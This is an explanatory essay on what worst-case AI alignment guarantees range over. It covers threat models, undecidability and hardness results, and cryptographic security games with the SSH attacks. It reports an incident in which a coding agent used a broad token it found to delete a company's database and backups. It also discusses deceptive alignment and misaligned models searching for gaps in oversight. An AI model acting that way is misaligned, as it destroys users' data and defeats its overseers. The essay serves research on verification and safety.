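# What a worst-case AI alignment guarantee ranges over

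## What a worst-case guarantee says

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In this field, a worst-case guarantee is a claim that a system satisfies a written property, called its specification, in every case of a stated kind, including the case an opponent would pick to make the system fail. An average-case guarantee is the weaker claim that the system satisfies its specification in a certain share of cases from a certain source. Ordinary testing supports this weaker kind of claim. Researchers want worst-case guarantees for AI because a single failure by a capable system with wide access may do irreversible damage.

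Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers. The agent consists of a trained model, which reads messages and log files and writes commands, and an ordinary program, which carries out the commands. The agent installs updates, restarts crashed services and frees disk space, but it must never destroy the backups.

Something close to this failure happened on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes car rental software, with one call to the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. On the user's machine, it found an access token with the widest permissions Railway offers. An old endpoint of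 Railway's programming interface ran the deletion at once, where the dashboard would have waited 48 hours. The deletion also reached the backups, which then looked unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full.

### Training and misalignment

Developers can't write the rule about backups into the model as they could into an ordinary program, because they train the model instead of writing it. The model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers start with random weights and choose a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the wanted one. They then run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the loss on a few examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. They want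 a low expected loss over all the examples the model could encounter, but they have only a finite sample, so they lower the average loss on that sample and check the result on examples they held back.

This procedure selects weights based on the outputs they produce on the training examples. Many different internal computations produce the same outputs on those examples, and the procedure does not determine which one the network ends up with. The computation the network ends up with is its learned algorithm.

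A model is misaligned when it competently does something other than what its developers intended. Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe two causes. First, the model may fail to satisfy its training objective, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal function, the sample is finite, and the search stops short of the optimum. Second, the objective may fail to capture the developers' intent, which they consider practically impossible to write down in full. For example, a score for free disk space rewards deleting old files, including backups.

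Testing may not expose the problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when subtle cues indicate that it is in training and stops cooperating when the cues are missing. Such a model would have an excellent average over training-like cases.

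### The quantifiers

Written out, a worst-case guarantee has two quantifiers:

There is a system S such that, for every case c in the set C, S satisfies the specification in c.

The set C is the range of the guarantee. The words "there is" also need care, because a switched-off agent destroys no backup in any case in C. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, address this for language models that must not reveal a secret. Their defence problem is to modify the model so that it leaks no secret on any prompt and still answers a list of harmless requests correctly, since the problem would be trivial without the second condition.

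The average-case version replaces "for every" with a random draw:

When chance draws c from the distribution D, S satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − ε.

Most results about AI have a mixed form:

For every choice a that the adversary makes, S fails with probability at most δ.

The last two sentences both involve probability, but at different points. Chance picks the case in the average-case sentence, whereas in the mixed sentence the adversary picks the case and chance enters only afterwards, for instance when a language model samples its next word at random. Feng and Stiller's certification problem has the mixed form: for every prompt in a stated domain, the probability of a leak is at most τ. The certificate can therefore remain valid even if someone finds a leak, because a single leak refutes the claim that the model never leaks but doesn't establish that the probability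 for that prompt is above τ.

The random draw can also come before the adversary's choice. One standard measure of robustness for image classifiers draws a natural image at random, lets the adversary alter it slightly in the most damaging way, and averages the resulting loss over images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula. The measure takes the worst case near each image but averages across images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that this kind of local measure is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk over all inputs.

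A worst-case guarantee implies the average-case one over the same cases, since a minimum never exceeds a mean. A commenter under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on the different reasons for assuming the worst, makes this point. The commenter concludes that finding the system with the best worst case may be easy enough, but finding one whose worst case is acceptable is harder than the average-case task and, in machine learning, typically impossible. Whether that is right depends heavily on the set C.

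The converse does not hold, and random sampling is a poor way to establish a worst-case guarantee. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Sampling can also miss failures when there are far fewer possible inputs. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 prompts for each secret, so they knew exactly which prompts caused leaks. Among 30 pairs of secret and model that did leak, a random audit of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of pairs on average. That audit covers a sixteenth of the possible prompts, a far larger share than anyone could test for a model that accepts free text.

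### The adversary and the order of moves

In a worst-case guarantee, "the adversary chooses f" means "for every f", and doesn't predict that somebody will attack. In ARC's definition of a defence against tampered models, Christiano and colleagues call the adversary "shorthand for a universal quantifier" and restate the definition without an adversary. The restated definition is roughly that there is a detection strategy such that, for every first choice, on average over a random draw, and for the worst second choice, the strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

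What the game adds is a convenient way to keep track of order, and order changes the claim. Compare:

There is a filter that blocks every attack.
For every attack, there is a filter that blocks it.

In the first line the defender fixes the filter before the attack is chosen, while in the second the defender sees the attack first. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give a sequence of defences that satisfies the second line but not the first. The possible attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the defence in week t blocks the first t of them. Every attack is eventually blocked, but in any given week an opponent who looks at the current filter before moving can find an attack that works.

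If the list of attacks is finite and repairs last, the difference eventually disappears, because there is a last repair. Majumdar and Chavan bound how long this takes. Suppose there are N attacks, each attack still open has a probability of at least ε of being discovered in each round, repairs work, and later updates never undo them. Then after ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, the defence covers all N attacks with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million attacks, with ε and δ both at 1%, this is 1,843 rounds.

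This result depends mostly on the assumption about discovery. If testers have a 1% chance of finding each of a million open attacks, they will find ten thousand in the first round on average. Testers who find one failure per round cannot start with an ε above one in a million, and the same formula then gives about 18 million rounds. The paper also extends its model to repairs that cover whole families of attacks, which is probably the more realistic hope.

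The timing of a random draw also matters. In ARC's definition, the draw comes between the attacker's two choices. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could see the draw before making the first choice, no detection strategy would do better than random guessing, even for a very simple class of functions.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is the statement that fixes all of this. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Guarantees for AI need a somewhat finer division:

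- What the adversary chooses. It might be the wording of a support ticket that the server agent will read. Some limit is necessary, since an attacker who may rewrite the model's weights defeats any filter on its inputs.
- What the adversary knows. The usual rule, Kerckhoffs' principle, is to assume full knowledge of how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret such as a key, provided that he can easily replace it and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.
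- How much the adversary can compute. Some guarantees hold against unlimited computation, others only against an opponent with a realistic amount of time.
- When the adversary moves, and what it has seen by then.
- What remains to chance. A language model normally samples its words at random, and a guarantee may rely on that randomness or hand it to the adversary. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a security design for collaborating agents, hands it over.
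- What counts as success. If the agent renames a backup so that nobody can find it, or lets it expire, has it destroyed the backup? The specification has to settle this beforehand.

Changing one entry in the threat model can change whether a defence succeeds. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies defences that alter a model's outputs so that competitors cannot train a copy on them. One defence did well under one threat model but failed under another that let the attacker use a one-token prefix (a token is a word or part of a word). Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to keep to the stated threat model too, because an attack outside it may be informative but does not refute the defence's claim.

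### One rule, five ranges

The specification for the server agent is the same throughout, that it destroys no backup, but the range of cases the guarantee covers can vary in at least five ways. Unless stated otherwise, the model reads the inputs of an ordinary working day.

- Inputs: for every text the model might read, up to a stated length, this agent, with its present weights and permissions, destroys no backup.
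- Learned algorithms: for every algorithm that would have behaved as the model did in training, an agent built on that algorithm and watched by the company's monitor destroys no backup.
- Training runs: for every run of the training procedure, whatever the random seed, the order of the examples and (within a stated limit) the data, the resulting agent destroys no backup.
- Outputs: for every string the model might emit, the program that carries out its commands destroys no backup.
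- Deployment contexts: for every setting on a stated list, with its tools, permissions, users and neighbouring systems, the agent destroys no backup.

The guarantee over inputs covers one set of weights. If the company retrains with a new seed, it gets different weights that the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee over training runs still holds after retraining, but it does not cover strange inputs. Every run might produce an agent that works faultlessly on ordinary inputs but wipes the backups when it reads one peculiar string, which differs from run to run.

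Learned algorithms and training runs are easier to confuse. The guarantee over learned algorithms covers any algorithm that fits all the training behaviour, including those that SGD never reaches from any seed, which the guarantee over training runs leaves out. Conversely, a run on tampered data can produce an algorithm that does not fit the original examples, and only the guarantee over training runs covers that algorithm.

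*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a reason to doubt that it is worth covering algorithms that training would hardly ever produce. A misaligned model may search for whatever gap its overseers left, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. SGD, however, is not searching for a harmful model, so if dangerous algorithms are merely possible, the risk depends on how common they are among the ones training finds. The essay also gives the cryptographer's reply that a solution that works under pessimistic assumptions also works in every easier situation. That reply seems most persuasive when nobody can estimate how common the dangerous algorithms are, which is roughly the case now.

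The guarantee over outputs covers every string the model could emit, so it assumes nothing about the model itself. *AgentCrypt* uses this range: its adversary fully controls the language model but not the fixed checks on the model's inputs and outputs. If the server agent's program meets this guarantee, the guarantees over inputs, learned algorithms and training runs all follow within the same deployment, because whatever the model reads and however it was produced, it can only emit some string. Those guarantees do not imply the one over outputs, since a well-behaved model may never emit the command that would make a careless program violate the specification. The guarantee over outputs also requires a specification that a program can check, which plausibly includes "destroys no backup" but not "gives the administrator no misleading advice".

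Even when a guarantee covers every output, the effects of those outputs depend on where the program is deployed. Suppose the program refuses any command to delete a backup but allows the deletion of a storage volume. The backups are safe if they are separate from the volume, but not if deleting the volume also deletes them, as it did at Railway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes this dependence explicit. It calls for proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. If a world model of PocketOS's servers had included the dashboard's 48-hour delay but omitted the old endpoint, someone could have correctly proved, relative to that model, that no deletion takes effect immediately.

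## Why no guarantee can cover every case

Each of the five guarantees for the server agent is limited by a maximum text length, a fixed set of permissions, or a list of settings. Suppose the company dropped all these limits and demanded an agent that never destroys a backup in any case. The cases would then include an opponent overwriting the model's weights, replacing the program that carries out the model's commands, or taking the disks out of the rack and smashing them. No agent can meet this demand, and we don't need the theory of computation to see why.

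Several papers argue that advanced AI can't have a guarantee even if the opponent chooses only the model's input. Some of their arguments rely on questions that no algorithm can answer, some on questions that take too long to answer, and others on the fact that testers can try only finitely many inputs.

### Undecidable questions

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program and input. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends his result to almost any question about what programs do. As stated in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), the theorem concerns a set P of computable functions, where a computable function may give no answer on some inputs. If P contains some but not all computable functions,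 then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program computes a function in P.

For the server agent, P could be the set of functions that never output a command to delete a backup. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program computes a function in P. For any program T and input I, we can write a program Q that runs T on I, discards the result, and then outputs a command to delete a backup. If T runs forever, Q never outputs the command and is safe. If T stops, Q is unsafe. Checking Q would therefore tell us whether T stops on I, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input. The same argument works for any other P that meets the condition.

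Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this construction but replace the deletion with a command that harms humans. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment directly. They assume a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A verifier would have to read a model's code and decide whether the judge would accept the model's output on every input. They also describe a model that defeats any particular verifier by running a built-in copy of that verifier on the model's own code and then doing the opposite of the verdict.

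Programs like Q, whose behaviour depends on an arbitrary computation, are hard for anyone who must give a correct verdict on every program in finite time. A single program is never undecidable in this sense, because it is either safe or unsafe, and a one-line program can print the right answer. People may still be unable to find out which answer is right. For any sound proof system, some safe program cannot be proved safe in that system. Otherwise a computer could decide whether any given program is safe by searching for a proof of safety while running the program on more and more inputs to look for a violation.

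The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that deployed language models do not meet this assumption, since they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and compute with finite precision. Melo and colleagues similarly concede that a physical computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. They answer that checking one computer would take a much larger one, and checking the larger one would take one larger still. That may well be true, but it would show only that checking is impractical, not that it is impossible.

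### Questions that take too long

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, one could run the network on all 2^L inputs and ask the judge about each output. Feng and Stiller ran a check of this kind, with L equal to 12, when they tested all 4,096 prompts. This approach doesn't scale, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

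Even a method that avoids running every input probably can't be fast for every network. Katz and colleagues studied networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input, within stated bounds, that violates a simple linear condition. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, here a bad input, is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time on every instance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

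In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that the mirror-image question, whether a policy is safe on every input, is coNP-complete. The proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Yao builds a policy that reads an assignment of values to the variables and acts safely if the formula is true under that assignment and unsafely if it is false. This policy is safe on all 2^m inputs exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. The hard instances are therefore policies built around hard formulas, and they are hard for a verifier that must judge all of them correctly in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the architecture can express any such formula, and concluding that no polynomial-time verifier exists also requires P ≠ NP.

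Yao argues that tolerating rare failures doesn't make safety easier to verify. This is correct for tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the number of variables in the formula used in the proof, because a single false assignment makes the policy unsafe on a fraction 1/2^m of its inputs. Yao also claims that verification is hard at a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system, but this is wrong because 2^−m shrinks as m grows. At that tolerance, the proof covers only formulas with up to 29 variables, and a computer can try all 537 million assignments. For larger policies, testing 4.6 billion random inputs would expose an unsafe fraction above one in a billion with 99% probability. However, random testing supports only an average-case guarantee, and Yao's hardness proof still holds for the claim that no input is unsafe.

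*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports a more severe result by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2026). They studied an idealised transformer (the architecture behind current language models) in which each attention step reads from exactly one position in the text, whereas real models average over many positions. Verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case it takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer's description. This holds whether or not P = NP.

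Results like these are less discouraging than they sound. Großmann also mentions that checking a system against a specification in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. Yet Yao acknowledges that engineers have used this kind of checking, called model checking, on hardware and software for decades. The computation required limits the size of the systems they can check, but most circuits they want to check are not worst cases.

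### Finitely many tests

Suppose the verifier can only run the system and look at its outputs. For any finite list of tests, Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on every tested input and catastrophically on one input outside the list. This works for any model flexible enough to single out one input. Yao's opponent chooses the policy after seeing the tests. If the policy were fixed beforehand, random tests would at least give evidence about its average failure rate.

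Agarwal proves a version of this for systems defined by a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Each system outputs 1 on inputs x above θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output on every input outside the interval between those values, but only the first is aligned. A tester who makes n queries always leaves some untested interval of width at least 1/(n + 1). If 0.05 lies in the middle of that interval, a tester who never certifies a misaligned system must reject every aligned system whose threshold is in the interval's lower half.

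This example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the opponent places the pass mark after the tester has chosen the queries. A tester who knows that the mark is 0.05 can query x = 0.05, and that one answer separates 0.04 from 0.06. The second is that the tester is not allowed to look inside the system. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and such a procedure could read θ and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal nevertheless presents the barrier as one that no amount of computing power removes. That is true for verifiers that only query outputs. Reading the weights of a large network is admittedly much less informative than reading one number, but the barrier does not rule out proof. Agarwal's own introduction gives the counterexample of a sorting algorithm, which people trust because they can prove that it orders every one of infinitely many lists.

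### From "not every system" to "no system"

All these theorems concern procedures that must judge every system in some large class. The conclusion that people often draw from them is about individual systems. Compare:

No procedure gives the correct verdict on every system.
No system can have a guarantee.

Even if no procedure can judge the safety of every agent, a company doesn't need one that can. It can choose which agent to build, and may choose one whose safety it can prove. Alfonseca and colleagues note that some programs are predictable even though the halting problem is undecidable.

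Agarwal combines the results into a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast all at once. A verifier can have any two of these properties. A developer who designs for verification can give up completeness. For example, a checker could accept the server agent's command program only if its code contains no deletion instruction and no way to start other programs. Rice's theorem does not apply to this check because the check examines the program's text, not the function it computes. The checker would reject many harmless programs, such as one with a deletion instruction that it never reaches, and the developer would have to rewrite them.

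Incompleteness can severely limit what a method can certify about a neural network. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but none larger. Agarwal takes the failure on the whole region as confirmation of the theorem about finite tests. This seems mistaken, since the method doesn't test single inputs. The network also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may have violated the condition somewhere in the region, in which case no sound method could have certified the whole region.

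Melo and colleagues mainly propose that developers build for verification by starting from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the wanted property, and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to have the property. Their basic requirement is that every system halts, as feed-forward networks and finite combinations of them do. For any model that halts, they suggest running the judge function on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a default it accepts.

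A developer can guarantee halting fairly easily by stopping any program after a fixed number of steps and returning a default answer, and an agent that runs for months can work as a series of bounded runs. The judge is a bigger problem. It has to run every time, its defaults make the system less useful, and somebody has to write it, which the paper leaves aside as a separate problem. Safety is also harder to preserve than halting when parts are combined. A judge that looks at one command at a time might allow the server agent to rename a backup as an ordinary file, and later allow it to delete that file because it looks ordinary.

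Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted classes of programs as useless for containing a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any computer program, takes the state of the world as input, and has at least one operation that harms humans. But a machine can run arbitrary programs without letting their results trigger the harmful operation. For example, cloud providers run customers' code without knowing whether it will ever stop, and that code can't delete backups it has no access to. The objection to restricted classes is stronger for a specification as broad as "harms no human", because it's hard to see which operations a machine working on epidemics or poverty wouldn't need.

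Gumbau Mezquita argues, against Melo and colleagues, that finite, halting systems do not escape undecidability. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that anyone can in principle check one finite configuration exhaustively, but argues that a lasting guarantee has to cover all finite configurations. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof encodes a machine's run as a finite grid of times and memory positions. This result, too, is about arbitrary instances, in this case sentences, so a particular safety claim may still have a short proof that covers every size, as the claim about sorting does.

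The paper adds an argument about systems that modify themselves. It assumes an update rule that turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the next update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but this doesn't follow. The server agent could retrain its model every night while the program that carries out commands stays fixed and refuses all deletions. The agent's behaviour would keep changing, and the backups would remain safe. An update rule that always keeps this program in place never makes a safe agent unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply.

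To show that safe systems are impossible to build, and not just hard to check, one would have to show that there are none for a developer to find. Yao also attempts this, claiming that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. In the proof, Yao defines a safety margin, counts a network as safe if its margin is at least some ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the weights. But then any network with a margin above ε is surrounded by a neighbourhood of safe networks, which has positive measure.

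### Which worst case matters

Großmann defends worst-case analysis as the right test for general guarantees, because they have to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. Rare cases matter more when a system makes many decisions. Yao calculates that one that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days.

This is a good reason to insist on the worst case over the inputs that a system will meet. The hardness results that Großmann cites, however, take the worst case over the systems that somebody might hand to a verifier. If the company can verify its own agent, it doesn't matter to the company that nobody can verify some other networks. Großmann concedes most of this, writing that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions and that the results do not make every restricted system hard to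 verify. Given that concession, calling alignment "not solvable" means that no general method can certify it across open-ended deployment, which is much easier to accept. The hardness results are still a warning to developers who train a large network first and look for a proof afterwards, because nobody designed that network to be easy to verify, even if it isn't the worst possible one.

Yao assumes the worst for the same reason given in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which is that a misaligned system searches for gaps. Programmers use the sorting method Quicksort even though it is slow on a few inputs, because those inputs are rare, but rarity offers little protection against a system that looks for them. Suppose that one sequence of commands in a billion gets past the server agent's command program. An agent that issued commands at random would almost never find it, but a capable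 agent that was trying to delete the backups and could read the program's source code might find it in an afternoon.

The argument is convincing if the system is misaligned and can bring about the cases it looks for. Average behavior over ordinary working days is then a poor measure of the risk, and a guarantee should cover every command the agent might issue and every input it can arrange for itself. There is much less reason to expect a network as hard to verify as Yao's formulas, because SGD isn't searching for one, though a misaligned model that helped write its own successor might search for one.

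## How cryptography defines its adversary

Cryptographers have always had to plan for an opponent who looks for the one case that breaks their system, but for a long time they had no exact statement of what breaking it meant. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), an essay about research on alignment, describes how the early work went. People told stories about how somebody might learn something about your secret, and only gradually turned these stories into definitions. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the most influential definition, semantic security, in the early 1980s. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if anything an opponent with realistic computing power can work out about a message from its encryption, the opponent could have worked out about as well without it. (The length of the message is the usual exception.)

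"Anything" covers every fact about every message, so the definition is awkward to use in a proof. Goldwasser and Micali showed that a scheme satisfies the definition if no such opponent can do noticeably better than chance in a guessing game.

### The chosen-plaintext game

Suppose the company's server agent sends its commands to other machines over an encrypted connection. Cryptographers call the original message the plaintext and its encrypted form the ciphertext. The game goes as follows:

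1. A referee draws a secret key at random and tosses a fair coin.
2. The adversary submits any messages it likes and receives their encryptions under that key.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The referee encrypts m₀ if the coin came up heads and m₁ if it came up tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which of the two messages it received.

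An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and guesses blindly is right half the time, so what counts is the distance from one half:

advantage = | Pr[the guess is right] − 1/2 |

The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1/2 for an adversary that is always right. A scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks if every adversary within stated limits on time and number of requests has an advantage of at most a tiny δ. This is a worst-case guarantee of the mixed form, because the adversary picks the messages but the key and the coin flip are random. The designer therefore doesn't need to know what people will encrypt. For example, if the server agent only ever sends "restart" or "delete" (padded to the same length), the guarantee covers that pair too.

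The adversary can always win this game against a deterministic cipher, meaning one that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key, however good the cipher is otherwise. In step 2 the adversary asks for the encryption of m₀. In step 3 it compares the new ciphertext with the one it already has, and guesses m₀ if they are equal and m₁ if they differ. The guess is always right because two different messages can't have the same ciphertext if the receiver is to decrypt them. An eavesdropper who has once seen the ciphertext of a restart command would likewise recognise every later one. A secure scheme has to mix in something that changes from message to message, such as fresh random bits or a counter.

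### Unlimited and limited adversaries

The one-time pad is secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Its key is a random string of n bits, as long as the message. The sender combines the key and the message bit by bit with exclusive or (written ⊕), which gives 0 for equal bits and 1 for different ones. The receiver combines the result with the same key to recover the message.

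Suppose the adversary sees a ciphertext c. For each possible message m, exactly one key, m ⊕ c, turns m into c, and that key has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Every message was therefore equally likely to produce c, so the adversary's advantage is exactly 0 even if it can try every key.

Each key can be used for only one message. If the sender uses it twice, the adversary can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂. The pad with a reused key is also a deterministic cipher, so the adversary wins the game as soon as step 2 allows even one request. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this limitation is unavoidable, because perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

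Public-key encryption avoids the need to share a long secret beforehand. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a second key for decrypting. No such scheme is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power, because the adversary can use the public key to encrypt m₀ with every possible choice of random bits and check whether any result matches the ciphertext from step 3.

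The definition for public-key schemes therefore covers only adversaries that run in polynomial time, meaning that their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. To meet the definition, a scheme must ensure that, as keys get longer, each such adversary's advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length.

Nobody has proved that any public-key scheme meets this definition. A proof would imply P ≠ NP, since a guessed decryption key is quick to check. It would also have to show more than P ≠ NP, because an NP-complete problem may be hard only on a few strange instances, while a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every random key. Cryptographers therefore assume that certain problems, such as factoring the product of two large primes, are hard on random instances, because many people have tried and failed to solve them quickly. Whether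 the assumption holds also depends on the adversary's machine. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to factor in polynomial time on a quantum computer.

### Reductions

A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could solve the problem cryptographers assume is hard. Counter mode gives a fairly short example. It uses a block cipher, an algorithm that scrambles fixed-length blocks, often 128 bits long, under a secret key. The sender keeps a counter, runs the block cipher on successive counter values, and combines the outputs with the message as if the outputs were a one-time pad.

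The lecture slides *Using Symmetric Key Cryptography to Build Secure Channels* (Onassis Foundation, 2010) state that counter mode is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks if the block cipher is a pseudorandom function. A cipher is a pseudorandom function if no efficient test can distinguish it, under a random secret key, from a function picked at random.

To see why, suppose an adversary beats counter mode by guessing right with probability 1/2 + α. We can turn this adversary into a test of the block cipher. We get a sealed box that contains either the cipher with a secret key or a truly random function. We play the referee, use the box for all the encryption, and watch whether the adversary guesses right.

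If the box contains the cipher, the adversary is playing against real counter mode and is right with probability 1/2 + α. If the box contains a random function and no counter value repeats, each block is fresh and random, so the adversary is playing against a one-time pad and is right with probability exactly 1/2. So if we answer "cipher" whenever the adversary guesses right, the probability of that answer is α higher for the cipher than for the random function. If no efficient test can achieve a difference above 2⁻⁴⁰, no efficient adversary can have an α above 2⁻⁴⁰.

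The proof doesn't depend on how the adversary works, so it covers every efficient attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It doesn't establish that the block cipher is secure, but it reduces the security of counter mode to the security of the cipher, which many people have already spent years trying to break.

### Chosen ciphertexts

An adversary in the chosen-plaintext game only listens, but real attackers can also change messages. The Onassis Foundation slides point out that an attacker can alter a counter-mode ciphertext so that it decrypts to a different message, and that this doesn't contradict chosen-plaintext security. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. If an attacker knows that an instruction to the server agent begins with "keep", they can XOR the first four bytes of the ciphertext with "keep" ⊕ "wipe", and the agent will read "wipe" instead.

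In the chosen-ciphertext game, the adversary can also submit ciphertexts and receive their decryptions, except for the ciphertext from step 3. The adversary can immediately break counter mode used on its own by flipping one bit of the ciphertext from step 3, requesting the decryption of the result, and flipping the same bit back in the decrypted text.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker can recover a secret message with much less than the ability to decrypt almost anything. Many web servers at the time used RSA encryption, in which anyone can multiply a ciphertext by a suitable number and so multiply the hidden plaintext by a factor s of their choice. The standard for formatting messages, PKCS #1, required each plaintext to start with two particular bytes, and some servers returned a distinct error when a decrypted message did not. Whenever a server accepted the format,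 the attacker learned that the secret message times s lay in a narrow range. By trying different values of s, the attacker could narrow the possibilities to a single message after roughly a million queries.

Theorists had already defined chosen-ciphertext security around 1990, but Bleichenbacher's attack persuaded engineers that they needed it. A new version of the standard later in 1998 introduced a different format, OAEP, which came with a security proof.

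### The proof for SSH and the attack it missed

SSH is the protocol that administrators and agents like the company's use to log in to remote machines. It sends data in packets, each made up of a four-byte packet length, a one-byte padding length, the content and random padding, in that order. SSH encrypts all of this, including the packet length, to hide where packets begin and end. It also appends a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed with a secret key, so that the receiver can detect any change.

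The original design used cipher block chaining (CBC). If F is the block cipher under the secret key, the sender combines each plaintext block pᵢ with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, and the receiver reverses this:

cᵢ = F(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ pᵢ)
pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ F⁻¹(cᵢ)

SSH chained the first block of each packet to the previous packet's last ciphertext block. In February 2002 Dai pointed out that this makes SSH insecure as defined by the guessing game, because an attacker can see that last block before choosing the next message. The attacker picks the message so that the input to F repeats an earlier one if a guess about an earlier plaintext is right. F is deterministic, so a repeated output confirms the guess.

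Later that year, in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) proposed several small changes to SSH and proved that the changed versions were secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Their security game was slightly stronger than the usual one because it accounted for the packet numbers that SSH includes in each MAC. One version kept CBC but started every packet from a fresh random block, and another used counter mode. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) wrote that encryption in an SSH program with the draft's changes would "provably resist" the listed attacks.

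The attack that this work missed came in 2009. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, recovered actual plaintext from OpenSSH, which with its derivatives accounted for more than 80% of SSH installations. It goes like this:

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block c\* from the connection, along with the block before it, and waits until the connection is quiet.
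2. The attacker sends c\* to the server as if it were the first block of a new packet. The server decrypts it and combines the result with the last ciphertext block it received. The attacker knows both of the blocks used in chaining, so any bit the attacker learns about this new plaintext reveals the same bit of the original one.
3. The server reads the first 32 bits of the new plaintext as a packet length. OpenSSH rejects lengths below 5 or above 2¹⁸ and sends an error message. If no such message arrives, the first 14 bits must all be zero, and the attacker has 14 bits of the original plaintext. This happens with probability of about 2⁻¹⁴, or one in 16,384.
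4. OpenSSH then checks that the length fits a whole number of blocks, and closes the connection without an error message if it doesn't. With 16-byte blocks, both checks succeed with probability of about 2⁻¹⁸, or one in 262,144. The server then waits for the rest of the packet.
5. The attacker feeds it random blocks, one at a time. When the server has as much data as the length calls for, it checks the MAC, finds it wrong and sends an error. The number of blocks it accepted reveals the length, and with it 32 bits of the original plaintext.

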